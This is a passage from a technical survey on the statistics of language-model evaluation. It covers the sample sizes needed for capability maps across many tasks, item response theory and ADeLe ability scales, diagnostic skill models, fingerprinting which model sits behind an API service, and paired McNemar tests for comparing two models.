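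More recent maps make a similar trade-off. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) covers 143 work activities with 50 items each, or 7,150 in total, which gives a worst-case error of about 14 points per activity. Reducing that error to 5 points for every activity would take 55,055 items. An error of 14 points is still small enough to distinguish an activity that a model nearly always manages from one that it fails half the time.

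These figures give 95% confidence for each task taken separately. Over 57 subjects, about three intervals will miss the true score on average, and if the errors are independent there is a 5% chance that all 57 contain it. To be 95% confident in all 57 intervals at once, the evaluator can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the subjects. This raises z from 1.96 to 3.33 and the number of items to 1,108 per subject, or about 63,000 in total.

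Readers who scan the results for the worst subject need this adjustment, because the lowest score is more likely than the others to be low by chance. It is unnecessary for readers who look up only one subject, chosen in advance.

### No cheaper way for unrelated tasks

Wu and colleagues show that, for unrelated tasks, no evaluation method can avoid multiplying the number of test items by the number of tasks, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. They use the word *environment* for a distribution of inputs in which somebody uses the model, such as the requests that one hospital sends. Estimating the failure rate in each of m environments to within ε can take a number of runs proportional to m/ε², even if the evaluator chooses every item based on earlier answers.

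In their proof, each environment contains a single question, and a separate coin flip for each environment decides whether the model gets it wrong with probability ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε. An estimate accurate to within ε is enough to tell which probability was chosen. Distinguishing two probabilities that close together takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, and runs in one environment give no information about the others, so evaluating all m environments takes on the order of m/ε² runs.

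Wu and colleagues add that estimating only the worst failure rate takes about as much testing as estimating the rate in every environment. Suppose a safety team wants to know a model's highest failure rate across 100 environments, such as groups of users. The model fails 10% of the time in 99 of them and might fail 20% of the time in the other. Any of the 100 could be the bad one, so the team has to test them all well enough to notice it.

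### Sharing one sample between overlapping tasks

Estimating performance can take far fewer test items if the environments have items in common. For example, a company might have a large pool of customer questions and 100 clients, each of which sends questions drawn evenly from its own half of the pool. A question that falls in 50 of those halves is evidence about 50 clients, so the company can draw one sample from the whole pool and reweight the results for each client.

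How well this works depends on whether a single sampling distribution q can cover all the environments p₁, …, pₘ. The *χ² divergence* measures how badly q covers one environment p:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(x)(p(x)/q(x) − 1)²,

where the sum runs over all items x. It is zero when p and q are the same, and large when p often produces items that q rarely does. For any choice of q, some environment has the largest divergence. The *χ²-radius*, V, is that largest divergence under the best choice of q:

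V = min over q of max over i of χ²(pᵢ‖q).

V is 0 if all the environments are identical and m − 1 if m environments have no items in common. The 57 MMLU subjects have no items in common, so V is 56 and sharing items across subjects does not reduce the number needed.

The protocol is a form of *importance weighting*:

1. Draw n items from q, run the model once on each, and record 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.
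2. For environment i, multiply each result by the weight pᵢ(x)/q(x). An item that is twice as common in the environment as in the sample counts double, and an item that never occurs there counts for nothing.
3. Divide the weighted results into equal blocks, average each block, and take the median of the averages.
4. Repeat the weighting and averaging for every other environment, with the same answers from the model.

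The weights correct for drawing items from q instead of pᵢ. An item x is drawn with probability q(x) and given weight pᵢ(x)/q(x), so q cancels out and the expected result is the failure rate in environment i. Weighting also increases the variance, which can be as high as 1 + V. Taking a median protects the estimate against an occasional item with a very large weight, because one extreme block cannot move the median far. With this protocol, a sample size proportional to (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε² is enough to estimate all m failure rates to within ε simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ.

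For the company with 100 clients, let q be uniform over the whole pool. The items in a client's half then have weight 2 and the others weight 0. The divergence is ½(2 − 1)² + ½(0 − 1)² = 1 for every client, so V is at most 1 no matter how many clients there are.

Suppose the company wants to estimate every client's failure rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all 100 estimates are that accurate. If it tests each client separately and divides the allowed chance of error among them, Hoeffding's inequality gives 1,659 items per client, or 165,900 in total. With a shared sample, the weighted results lie between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, which quadruples the Hoeffding size to 6,636. But the same 6,636 items can be used for all 100 clients, so the total is 4% of the number needed for separate tests.

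This calculation uses an ordinary average, which is safe here because no weight exceeds 2. The median protocol, which has to work even when some weights are huge, needs many more items. With the block size in Wu and colleagues' proof, it would take 13 blocks of 6,400 items, or 83,200 in total. The theorem is a good guide to how the required number of items grows, but it is a poor guide to how many an evaluation should use.

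With 10,000 clients instead of 100, the shared sample would grow only from 6,636 to 10,320 items. The growth comes from the log m term, and Wu and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this term in general, even when V is at most 1. They construct m half-pools and a model that fails slightly more often in one of them. An evaluator with accurate estimates for all m could tell which one. Each run provides only about ε² of information about which half-pool it is, and identifying one of m takes log m, so the evaluator needs at least on the order of log m/ε² runs.

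The number of environments can even be infinite. Suppose each item is a string of k bits, each bit is 1 with probability θ, and the evaluator wants the failure rate for every θ between 0 and 1. Nearby values of θ produce nearly the same mixture of strings, so a fine grid of values is enough to approximate the rest. The number of test items needed then grows as √k/ε², times a logarithmic factor.

The radius can overstate the difficulty. An environment might match q except on a small group of items that make up 0.1% of its own inputs but only one in a billion draws from q. Its divergence from q would be about 1,000, although those items can change the failure rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points. For this reason, Wu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound only where no environment puts far more weight than q on very rare items.

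A more practical obstacle is that the evaluator has to know how common each item is in each environment. Wu and colleagues assume these frequencies are fully known. A company with good logs can estimate them, but any error carries over into the weights.

### Tasks missing from the list

A capability map can be precise about every task on its list and still omit an important one. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks by the 41 general work activities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The benchmarks covered 24 activities but none of the other 17, which are physical and managerial.

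Existing benchmarks cover some areas much more than others. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The benchmarks centred on programming, while most employment and economic value lay elsewhere. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) looked for gaps by identifying the concepts that ten benchmarks activate inside a language model. Most concepts had low coverage, and legal concepts were among the least covered.

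Records of what people ask models to do could supply a better list, but they also have gaps. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* found that its work activities accounted for about 27% of all use of Anthropic's Claude models, and that no current usage data cover the full diversity of American work. Usage data also leave out jobs that people have not yet tried to give to a model, which may be the ones a buyer wants to know about.

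### Items and marks that mislead

The formulas require a random sample from the task, but many benchmarks contain whatever was easy to collect. Hendrycks and colleagues had students gather the MMLU questions from free online sources, including practice papers for professional exams, so a high score in professional law measures performance on exam questions of that kind and is only indirect evidence about legal work. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 27% of 445 benchmarks used convenience sampling to some extent, and that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review mostly covered academic work, so these figures may not hold for benchmarks that companies build privately.

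Some benchmarks select items that help rank models but don't give an accurate map of their capabilities. *OccuBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 100 professional scenarios. Its designers removed items that the agents always or never solved, and for each remaining task they kept the difficulty level with the lowest success rate, to separate models as sharply as possible. An agent's score therefore does not estimate how often it would succeed in those jobs.

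Rudd and colleagues suggest comparing test scores with user surveys. If scores are high but users are unhappy, the test items probably don't represent what users do. They also warn that user feedback tends to be negative, so a test built from complaints would make a model look worse than it is.

Errors in marking add a bias that more items won't remove. Cybenko and colleagues consider a model that scores 90% against an answer key that is 95% correct. The model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether its apparent mistakes fall on the questions where the key is wrong. In 2024, experts who checked 5,700 MMLU questions estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contain an error. In virology, they found that the key was wrong for 33% of questions, which makes a 5-point confidence interval for that subject meaningless.

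Adding items also has a limited effect on reliability when another language model is the only judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calculated reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four sets of open-ended questions. With a single judge and unlimited items, reliability would reach only 0.60 on the benchmark MT-Bench and 0.79 on Arena-Hard. On three of the four sets, two judges with 30 items were more reliable than one judge could be with any number of items.

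### Small groups of items

Benchmarks that cover many tasks tend to have too few items per task for precise estimates. OccuBench has 382 items for its 100 scenarios, an average of fewer than four each. If an agent completes three out of four, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 30% to 95%. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three. Adding items can be expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that legal experts annotated, cost an estimated $2 million.

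Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), the source of the FrontierMath and CUAD figures, warn in *Position* against using a benchmark's total size to justify the bell-curve approximation for its parts. They simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true success rates they knew. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall that still means they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have.

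The failure is much worse for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20, its estimated standard error is zero, and the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible success rate p instead of from the observed score. It includes every p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 of these standard errors of p. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

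Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely before the test. Both performed well in their simulations of independent items, even with very few items, and each takes a line or two of code.

Precision is harder to estimate when items come in groups. A reading test may have five questions about each passage, and one misreading of the passage may lead to five wrong answers. If the answers within each passage were always all right or all wrong, 500 questions would carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction, which adjusts the standard error for correlation within groups, also gave poor coverage in small simulated tests. They prefer a Bayesian model that gives each passage its own success rate.

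Four items are too few to be informative, whichever interval the evaluator uses. The evaluator can write more items, merge narrow tasks into broader ones, or assume that results on some tasks help to predict results on others.

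## Describing a model by a few underlying abilities

A model that can solve a hard algebra problem can usually solve an easy one too, so an evaluator may not have to test both. An evaluator can extend this idea by assuming that results on thousands of items follow from a few abilities, measuring only those abilities, and calculating the rest. A map of 10,000 items then needs perhaps five ability scores for each new model instead of 10,000 success rates, along with a description of each item that can be reused for all models. If the assumption is wrong, the calculated part of the map is wrong too, and the evaluator can't detect this from the five scores alone.

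### One ability

The standard tool is item response theory. Its two-parameter model gives the probability P that a model gets an item right as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its item discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and evaluators usually put the average model at 0. When θ equals b, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The larger a is, the more steeply that chance rises as ability passes b.

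For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, a model with ability 0 answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.5)), or 18%, and a model with ability 2 does so with probability 82%. With the same difficulty but a = 0.5, the probabilities would be 38% and 62%, so the models' answers would be much weaker evidence of which one is stronger.

The evaluator first estimates a and b for every item by running the items on many models. The evaluator then runs a new model on some of the items and finds the θ that makes its answers most probable. With this θ, the formula gives the model's chance of success on each of the remaining items. Adaptive tests use the same formula to pick informative items.

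The estimate depends on which items the model got right, as well as how many. Suppose two items both have b = 0, but one has a = 2 and the other has a = 0.5. A model that passes only the first gets an estimated ability of about 0.86, and a model that passes only the second gets about −0.86, although both scored 1 out of 2. A strong model would rarely fail the item with a = 2, so failing it lowers the estimate more than failing the other.

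Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks. They put models and benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never run on the same tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, with a logistic curve for each benchmark. A benchmark with a steep curve goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved over a small range of model ability, while one with a shallow curve separates models over a wider range.

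Describing a model by a single ability, θ, is a strong assumption because it gives the stronger model the better chance on every item for which a is positive. The formula therefore cannot describe models A and B from the first section, one of which could do the geometry proof and the other the translation. A version with several abilities replaces aθ with a sum, a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. This is reasonable for a problem that can be solved in two ways, but less reasonable for a task involving a Polish contract, which requires knowledge of both Polish and law.

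### How many abilities benchmark scores reveal

Researchers usually estimate the number of abilities from the correlations between benchmark scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis is similar, but it also allows each benchmark its own random error, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains.

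One component often dominates:

- *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that a single component explained 95% of the variance in 10 models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor with 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 well-known benchmarks.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one component with about half the variance, and a second that was borderline significant. High scorers on the second were good at agentic tasks (those that take many steps using software) and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models from Anthropic.

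For comparison, the first component in human test batteries typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

These percentages depend heavily on which models the researchers compared. For example, scores on a mathematics test and a writing test might each be the sum of a general ability and a separate talent for that subject, with each talent varying across models with a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points in a group of old and new models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.94, and the first component explains 97% of the variance. If general ability has a standard deviation of only 5 points among the latest models, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the first component's share to 75%, even though the tests and the abilities behind them are the same.

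Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured this effect on real leaderboards with a statistic called *effective dimensionality*. For k benchmarks, it is k²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal component of the standardised scores. It equals 1 if all the benchmarks are perfectly correlated and k if they are uncorrelated.

| Source of scores | Benchmarks | All models | Strongest models |
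|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 1.78 (4,576 models) | 3.94 (top 10%) |
| Versions 1 and 2 combined | 12 | 2.11 (295 models) | 4.80 (top half) |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 (37 models) | 4.74 (top half) |
| Epoch AI's collection | 31 | 7.12 (49 models) | 5.71 (top half) |

In three of the four rows, the strongest models differ from one another in more ways than the whole group does. In the last row they differ in fewer ways, perhaps because those 49 models were already near the frontier and half of them is a small group. The last row also has the highest numbers, because its benchmarks cover more kinds of work, from coding to video. Six benchmarks can show at most six dimensions.

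Release dates matter for the same reason. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations. Krakauer found that one component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a second ability, but the fall is in the direction we would expect from Wang's much larger samples.

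The extra dimensions matter when choosing among the best models. Wang split the 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six, and repeated this 500 times. In 92% of the splits, different models came first on the two sets. Some of that is noise between closely matched models, but a buyer can't assume that the leader of a general ranking will also lead on their own tasks.

A deeper problem with inferring abilities from correlations is that the analysis cannot find an ability that every model in the group shares. The ADeLe Team, whose own method comes next, points out that such an ability explains none of the variation between the models. The analysis also misses any ability that every model lacks. Similarly, the items in the four-model table that every model passed or failed show no difference between the models. The number of dimensions therefore counts the ways in which a particular group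 of models differs, and is a poor guide to how many things those models can do.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the correlations between benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives success on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same either way. But in the contingent world, a high general score is little evidence of how a model will do on a task that no developer has worked on, and a map of capabilities would be most useful for such tasks.

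### Scales fixed in advance

An alternative is to decide what the abilities are before looking at any model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). Their method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), has four steps.

1. Define the demands that an item can make. ADeLe has 18. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person.
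2. Rate every item on every demand from 0 to 5+, using a written rubric with three examples for each level. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which took 289,944 ratings.
3. Run the model on the items and work out its ability for each demand. At each level, keep only the items on which no other demand is higher, and record the success rate. Fit a falling curve through the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.
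4. Predict results on new items. GPT-4o rates the new item, and a statistical model trained on the tested model's earlier results turns the ratings into a probability of success. It also uses the chance of guessing the answer.

On knowledge of the natural sciences, for example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability score of 4.3, which means it should get about half the items at that level right, and more at lower levels. Its average on the 3,785 items used for the curve was 62%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a benchmark-maker added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, the average would drop below 40%, while the ability score would stay at 4.3. The ability score also depends only on Llama's answers, so a new and better model would not change it.

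Describing a model by its underlying abilities helps settle arguments about whether AI can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that one model can score above 90% on some reasoning tests and below 15% on others, because tests with the same label make very different demands. Saying that a model can reason up to about level 4 is more useful than giving either score.

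The ratings depend on judgement. Five people rated a sample of items and agreed on a consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with it averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The levels are also approximate. In the original scales, only a rule of thumb links each level to the share of people who would succeed, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* recalibrates the levels using human test results. Abilities above 5 are partly extrapolated, because there are few items at the top of the scale and the curve is fitted on the assumption that success falls to zero by level 20.

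### How well the scales predict

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, from the old and weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. They scored the predictions by *AUROC*, the chance that an item the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than an item it got wrong. Perfect ordering gives 1, while guessing or predicting the average success rate for every item gives 0.5.

The ADeLe Team's 2026 AUROCs range from 0.78 to 0.88 for new items from tasks the predictor had seen, and from 0.73 to 0.85 for tasks it had not seen. GPT-4o was the most predictable model in both cases. Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but their AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.87, so Microsoft is probably reporting AUROC rather than the percentage of predictions that were right.

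The 2025 preprint includes a harder test, in which the researchers withheld whole benchmarks from the predictor. It also compares the demand ratings with two alternatives based on the question's text, a language model fine-tuned to predict success and a method that uses averaged numerical representations of the words. The table gives average AUROCs, weighted toward stronger models.

| Predictor | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
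|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings predict no better than the fine-tuned model. They do better than it as the items become less familiar, as one would hope from general abilities. But an AUROC of 0.75 still means that the predictor ranks a success and a failure in the wrong order one time in four. The AUROC dropped most for reasoning models. For o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to gaps in the range of items and a shortage of very hard ones. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than o1, so an evaluator would learn less about them from version 1.0.

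The predictor in the table learned from each model's results on thousands of items, not from its 18 ability scores, so these results don't show that the scores can replace a test. The full battery is larger than MMLU, and over a third of it comes from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. A smaller selection called ADeLe-Light gave nearly the same profiles. The method mainly reduces testing afterwards, when the evaluator can predict results on a new task by rating its items, without running the model on them.

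### Skills that a model has or lacks

*Diagnostic classification* simplifies abilities further by treating each one as a skill that a model either has or lacks. With K skills there are 2ᴷ possible profiles, so ten skills give 1,024. If each skill had one item that required only that skill, and models never guessed or slipped, ten items would identify the profile. By the counting bound for exact maps, fewer than ten would not be enough unless the evaluator could rule out some profiles in advance.

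Most items require more than one skill. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction (Jo and Wilson, 2026, *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*). The evaluator records these requirements in a *Q-matrix*, a table with a row for each item, a column for each skill and a 1 wherever the item requires the skill. In the common DINA model, a test-taker with all the required skills gets the item right with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Anyone else gets it right with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. The DINO model requires only one of the listed skills, which suits problems that can be solved in several ways.

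An evaluator needs more items when models can slip or guess. Suppose the slip rate s is 10%, the guess rate g is 20%, and a model is equally likely to have a skill or lack it. After one right answer on a single-skill item, the chance that the model has the skill is 82%. To classify all ten skills correctly at least 95% of the time, whichever skills the model has, the evaluator could use 11 single-skill items for each skill and count seven or more right answers as mastery. That takes 110 items instead of 10 and assumes that the errors are independent.

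It also assumes that the evaluator knows s and g. Usually the evaluator has to estimate them, along with how common each profile is, from the answers of many test-takers. This is possible only if the model is *identifiable*, meaning that different values would produce different patterns of answers in the long run. If one item tests a single skill, the evaluator observes only the pass rate but has three unknowns: s, g and the share of test-takers with the skill. Each additional item testing that skill has its own s and g, so two items give three independent observations and five unknowns, and three items give seven of each.

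*On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (Fang, Liu and Ying, 2017) proves that, for any number of skills, the response probabilities and the shares of the profiles are identifiable if the Q-matrix contains three single-skill items for each skill. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. One single-skill item per skill is necessary to tell all the profiles apart, but does not guarantee that the evaluator can estimate the probabilities and shares. Even with three, the answers alone cannot show which group has the skill, so evaluators normally assume that it is the group that does better.

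For ten skills, the condition requires 30 single-skill items. With unlimited test-takers, that is enough to make estimation possible in principle, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate profile of any one test-taker. The theorem also assumes that every profile occurs in the population. Fang and colleagues simulated three skills with 2,000 test-takers, and their estimates came close to the true values. Public leaderboards hold results for thousands of language models, but many are near-copies of one another, and the models may not cover all 1,024 combinations of ten skills. Single-skill items are also scarce. Zhou and colleagues found very few items in their 20 benchmarks that made only one kind of demand.

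### The theory behind a score

Jo and Wilson argue that an evaluator cannot avoid assumptions by just reporting the percentage of right answers. Treating that percentage as a measure of capability presupposes a theory in which every item is equally informative and the errors are random and cancel out. They trace these assumptions to *classical test theory*, which describes an observed score as a true score plus error that averages zero. Item response theory and diagnostic classification are different theories, and their scores measure different things.

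All these theories come from testing people, whose slips are arguably close to random, whereas a language model's errors often depend on the question's wording, the format or the settings. Benchmark-makers typically write each question once, all in the same style, so the effects of wording may not cancel out across the test. Rewording each question several times helps, but the evaluator still has to choose which rewordings count as natural.

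Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models eight tasks from two benchmarks, with several wordings of each question, to show that the choice of theory matters. They analysed the answers using average accuracy, item response theory, diagnostic classification, and a network in which some skills depend on others.

Accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. Item response theory also separated some models that accuracy could not, and it needed fewer items. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on sarcasm detection, because that task's items were easier.

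The skill profiles differed more. Diagnostic classification could attribute poor results at recommending films only to weak social reasoning. The network included an extra skill, world knowledge, and could attribute the poor results partly to that, so it gave the models markedly higher social reasoning scores for the same answers.

Jo and Wilson chose the skills themselves and present the study as a demonstration, so it can't show how often such conflicts arise. It does suggest that the choice of theory matters more for mapping capabilities than for ranking models. The choice makes little difference to which of the seven models comes out best, but whether a model counts as good at social reasoning depends on which other skills were on the list.

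### Whether good predictions settle the matter

Jo and Wilson consider the reply that benchmarks are meant to predict what happens in use, so it doesn't matter whether the abilities are real. They accept that prediction should be the final test, but say an explicit theory makes it clearer what a score predicts.

The ADeLe results give this reply some support. The demand ratings predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than either alternative did, so an evaluator who wants predictions has good reason to use them. But this success doesn't show that the 18 abilities are the right ones. The fine-tuned language model predicted results on familiar tasks equally well without defining any abilities. Zhou and colleagues report comparably good predictions from only 6 of the dimensions, and the ADeLe Team says the initial choice of taxonomy is not that important. If several lists of abilities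 predict about equally well, an evaluator can't use good predictions to determine whether a model "has" social reasoning.

Accurate predictions of a model's performance are also weak evidence about its rare failures. If a model fails only on a small hidden block of inputs, like the one in Wu and colleagues' proof, a predictor that always predicts success will almost always be right but will miss every failure. A list of abilities helps predict these failures only if it includes whatever distinguishes the block from other inputs.

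For ordinary work, a user can check the predictions directly. A law firm could rate 385 of its own documents, chosen at random (enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points), predict how often a model will summarise them correctly, then run the model on all of them. If the prediction and the result agree, the firm can rely on the predicted average for similar documents, whether or not the abilities behind it are real. It would need to check again for a different kind of work or a new model.

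## Telling two models apart

A law firm choosing between two models only needs to know which one does better on its own documents, not a profile of either. An auditor may need even less, such as whether the model behind a web service is the one on the invoice. Knowing whether two models differ is almost no help in deciding which is better.

### Whether two models differ

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a single mismatch doesn't show that two models differ. The evaluator has to compare how often each model gives each answer.

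In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) told models apart using 96 requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet". Parikh put nearly all of them to 94 models at least eight times each and counted the answers to build a profile of each model. To identify an unlabelled model, Parikh picked the profile under which its answers were most probable. Models mostly give the same answers, so the exceptions are the most useful for identification. A model that answers "petrichor" where most answer "lavender" tends to give that answer again.

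| Questions | Correct model, one answer each | Correct model, two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. The counting bound for exact maps gives a minimum of 7 questions for 94 models if answers are yes or no and never vary. With two answers each, ten random questions identified the model 67.5% of the time, while ten chosen because they had separated the models well on other samples identified it 81.1% of the time.

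Parikh then checked 96 services that sell access to 13 open models, and 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One service sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Gemma 4. It also called itself Gemma 4 and billed for exactly the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) that Gemma 4 would use. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts.

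A more sensitive test compares two sources directly. Parikh measured the distance between their answer counts, then shuffled the answers between them 1,000 times to see how often chance produced a distance as large. Of the 96 services, 22 differed from other providers of the same model by this test, but 18 of those 22 still matched the model they claimed to serve. One cause was that some providers had switched on the model's reasoning and others had not. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as the same model before testing whether two models differ.

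Questions aimed at a suspected difference work better than general ones. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, trained 100 variants of a small Qwen model, half of them partly on material about politics and government, and tried to tell from a variant's answers which half it belonged to. Questions about politics worked best, a mixture came second, and questions on topics outside all the training sets worked worst. The order was the same in two other tasks, which were to detect a hidden instruction to favour "natural" approaches when giving advice and to detect access to restricted company documents.

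Helm and colleagues' theory explains why a few questions can be enough. If a share ρ of the available questions reveals nothing about the difference, the chance that m random questions all miss it is ρᵐ. When 70% of questions are useless, 11 random ones bring that chance below 2.5%, and when 90% are useless, it takes 36. Including a question that reveals the difference guarantees only that the evaluator can do better than guessing, and only with enough labelled models to learn from. In one of their simulations, the classes differed in ten independent ways, and 100 labelled models were too few however many questions they used.

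None of this is evidence of ability. "Name a sound" has no right answer, and a model's reply to it doesn't show how good the model is at law. Two equally capable models may be easy to tell apart. Identifying a model helps an evaluator judge its ability only if the evaluator already has test results for that model, and even then the service may run it with different settings from those tested. Parikh's method also assigns any model outside the 94 to its nearest relative, which may be much weaker or stronger.

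### Comparing answers to the same items

To find out which model is better, the evaluator draws items at random from the domain, gives the same items to both models and sorts the results into four groups. Here is an invented example with 1,000 items:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 760 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 140 |

Model A scores 82% and model B scores 80%. They had the same result on 900 items, so only the other 100 are evidence about which model is better. A got 60 of those right and B got the other 40. The *disagreement rate*, the share of items on which the two models' results differ, is 10%.

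If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. *McNemar's test*, published in 1947, calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For a split of 60 to 40 in either direction, the probability is 5.7%, just above the conventional 5% threshold for significance. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this exact version of the test to compare a Yiddish model with Llama 3.1 8B.

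There is also an approximate version. With b disagreements won by one model and c by the other, it calculates

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c).

Here that is 20²/100 = 4, which corresponds to a probability of 4.6%. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a corrected form that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring. That gives 3.61, which brings the probability back up to 5.7%.

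So the same results can be significant or not depending on the version of the test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a real case on the HellaSwag benchmark, where Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items. The approximate test gave 4.9% and the exact test 5.4%. An evaluator should choose the version in advance and treat a result this close to the threshold as borderline, whichever side it falls on.

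McNemar's test doesn't show how large the difference is. If the 60–40 split had come from 100,000 items instead of 1,000, the probability would be the same, but the gap would be 0.02 points instead of 2. The evaluator should therefore also report an interval for the gap. Its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n,

which is 1.0 point in the example, so the 95% interval runs from just above 0 to just under 4 points. If the two scores had come from separate samples of 1,000 items, the interval would run from −1.4 to 5.4 points. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) pairs the exact test with Newcombe's interval, a refinement that is safer for small samples.

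### How many items a difference takes

Suppose the true gap is δ. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of samples, the observed gap is no more than 0.84 standard errors below δ. For 80% power, δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

If each model answers its own random sample of n items, the variances of the two scores add up. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

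n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/δ²,

where p_A and p_B are the true success rates and 7.85 is 2.80² before rounding. Near 80%, the part in brackets is 0.32. Detecting a gap of 2 points then takes 7.85 × 0.32/0.0004, or about 6,280 items for each model.

When both models answer the same items, each item contributes +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if they agree. With a disagreement rate of d, the variance of these values is d − δ². For close models δ² is tiny, so

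n ≈ 7.85 × d/δ².

With 10% disagreement, detecting the 2-point gap takes about 1,960 items, or 3,920 answers from the two models together. The independent design needs about 12,560 answers.

| Items for 80% power | Gap of 4 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same items, 5% disagreement | 245 | 981 | 3,920 | 15,700 |
| Same items, 10% disagreement | 491 | 1,960 | 7,850 | 31,400 |
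| Same items, 20% disagreement | 981 | 3,920 | 15,700 | 62,800 |
| Separate items, both near 80% | 1,570 | 6,280 | 25,100 | 100,000 |

Because the gap is squared in both formulas, halving it quadruples the number of items needed. If two models disagree on 10% of items, detecting a half-point gap requires 31,400 items, more than twice the size of MMLU's test set.

Pairing helps because models tend to fail the same items. If their successes were unrelated, two models at 80% would disagree on 32% of items, and the paired test would also need 6,280 items. In the earlier example of models at 86% and 84%, separate samples of 1,000 items gave a 24% chance of detecting the gap. If both models answer the same 1,000 items and disagree on 10% of them, the chance is about 52%.

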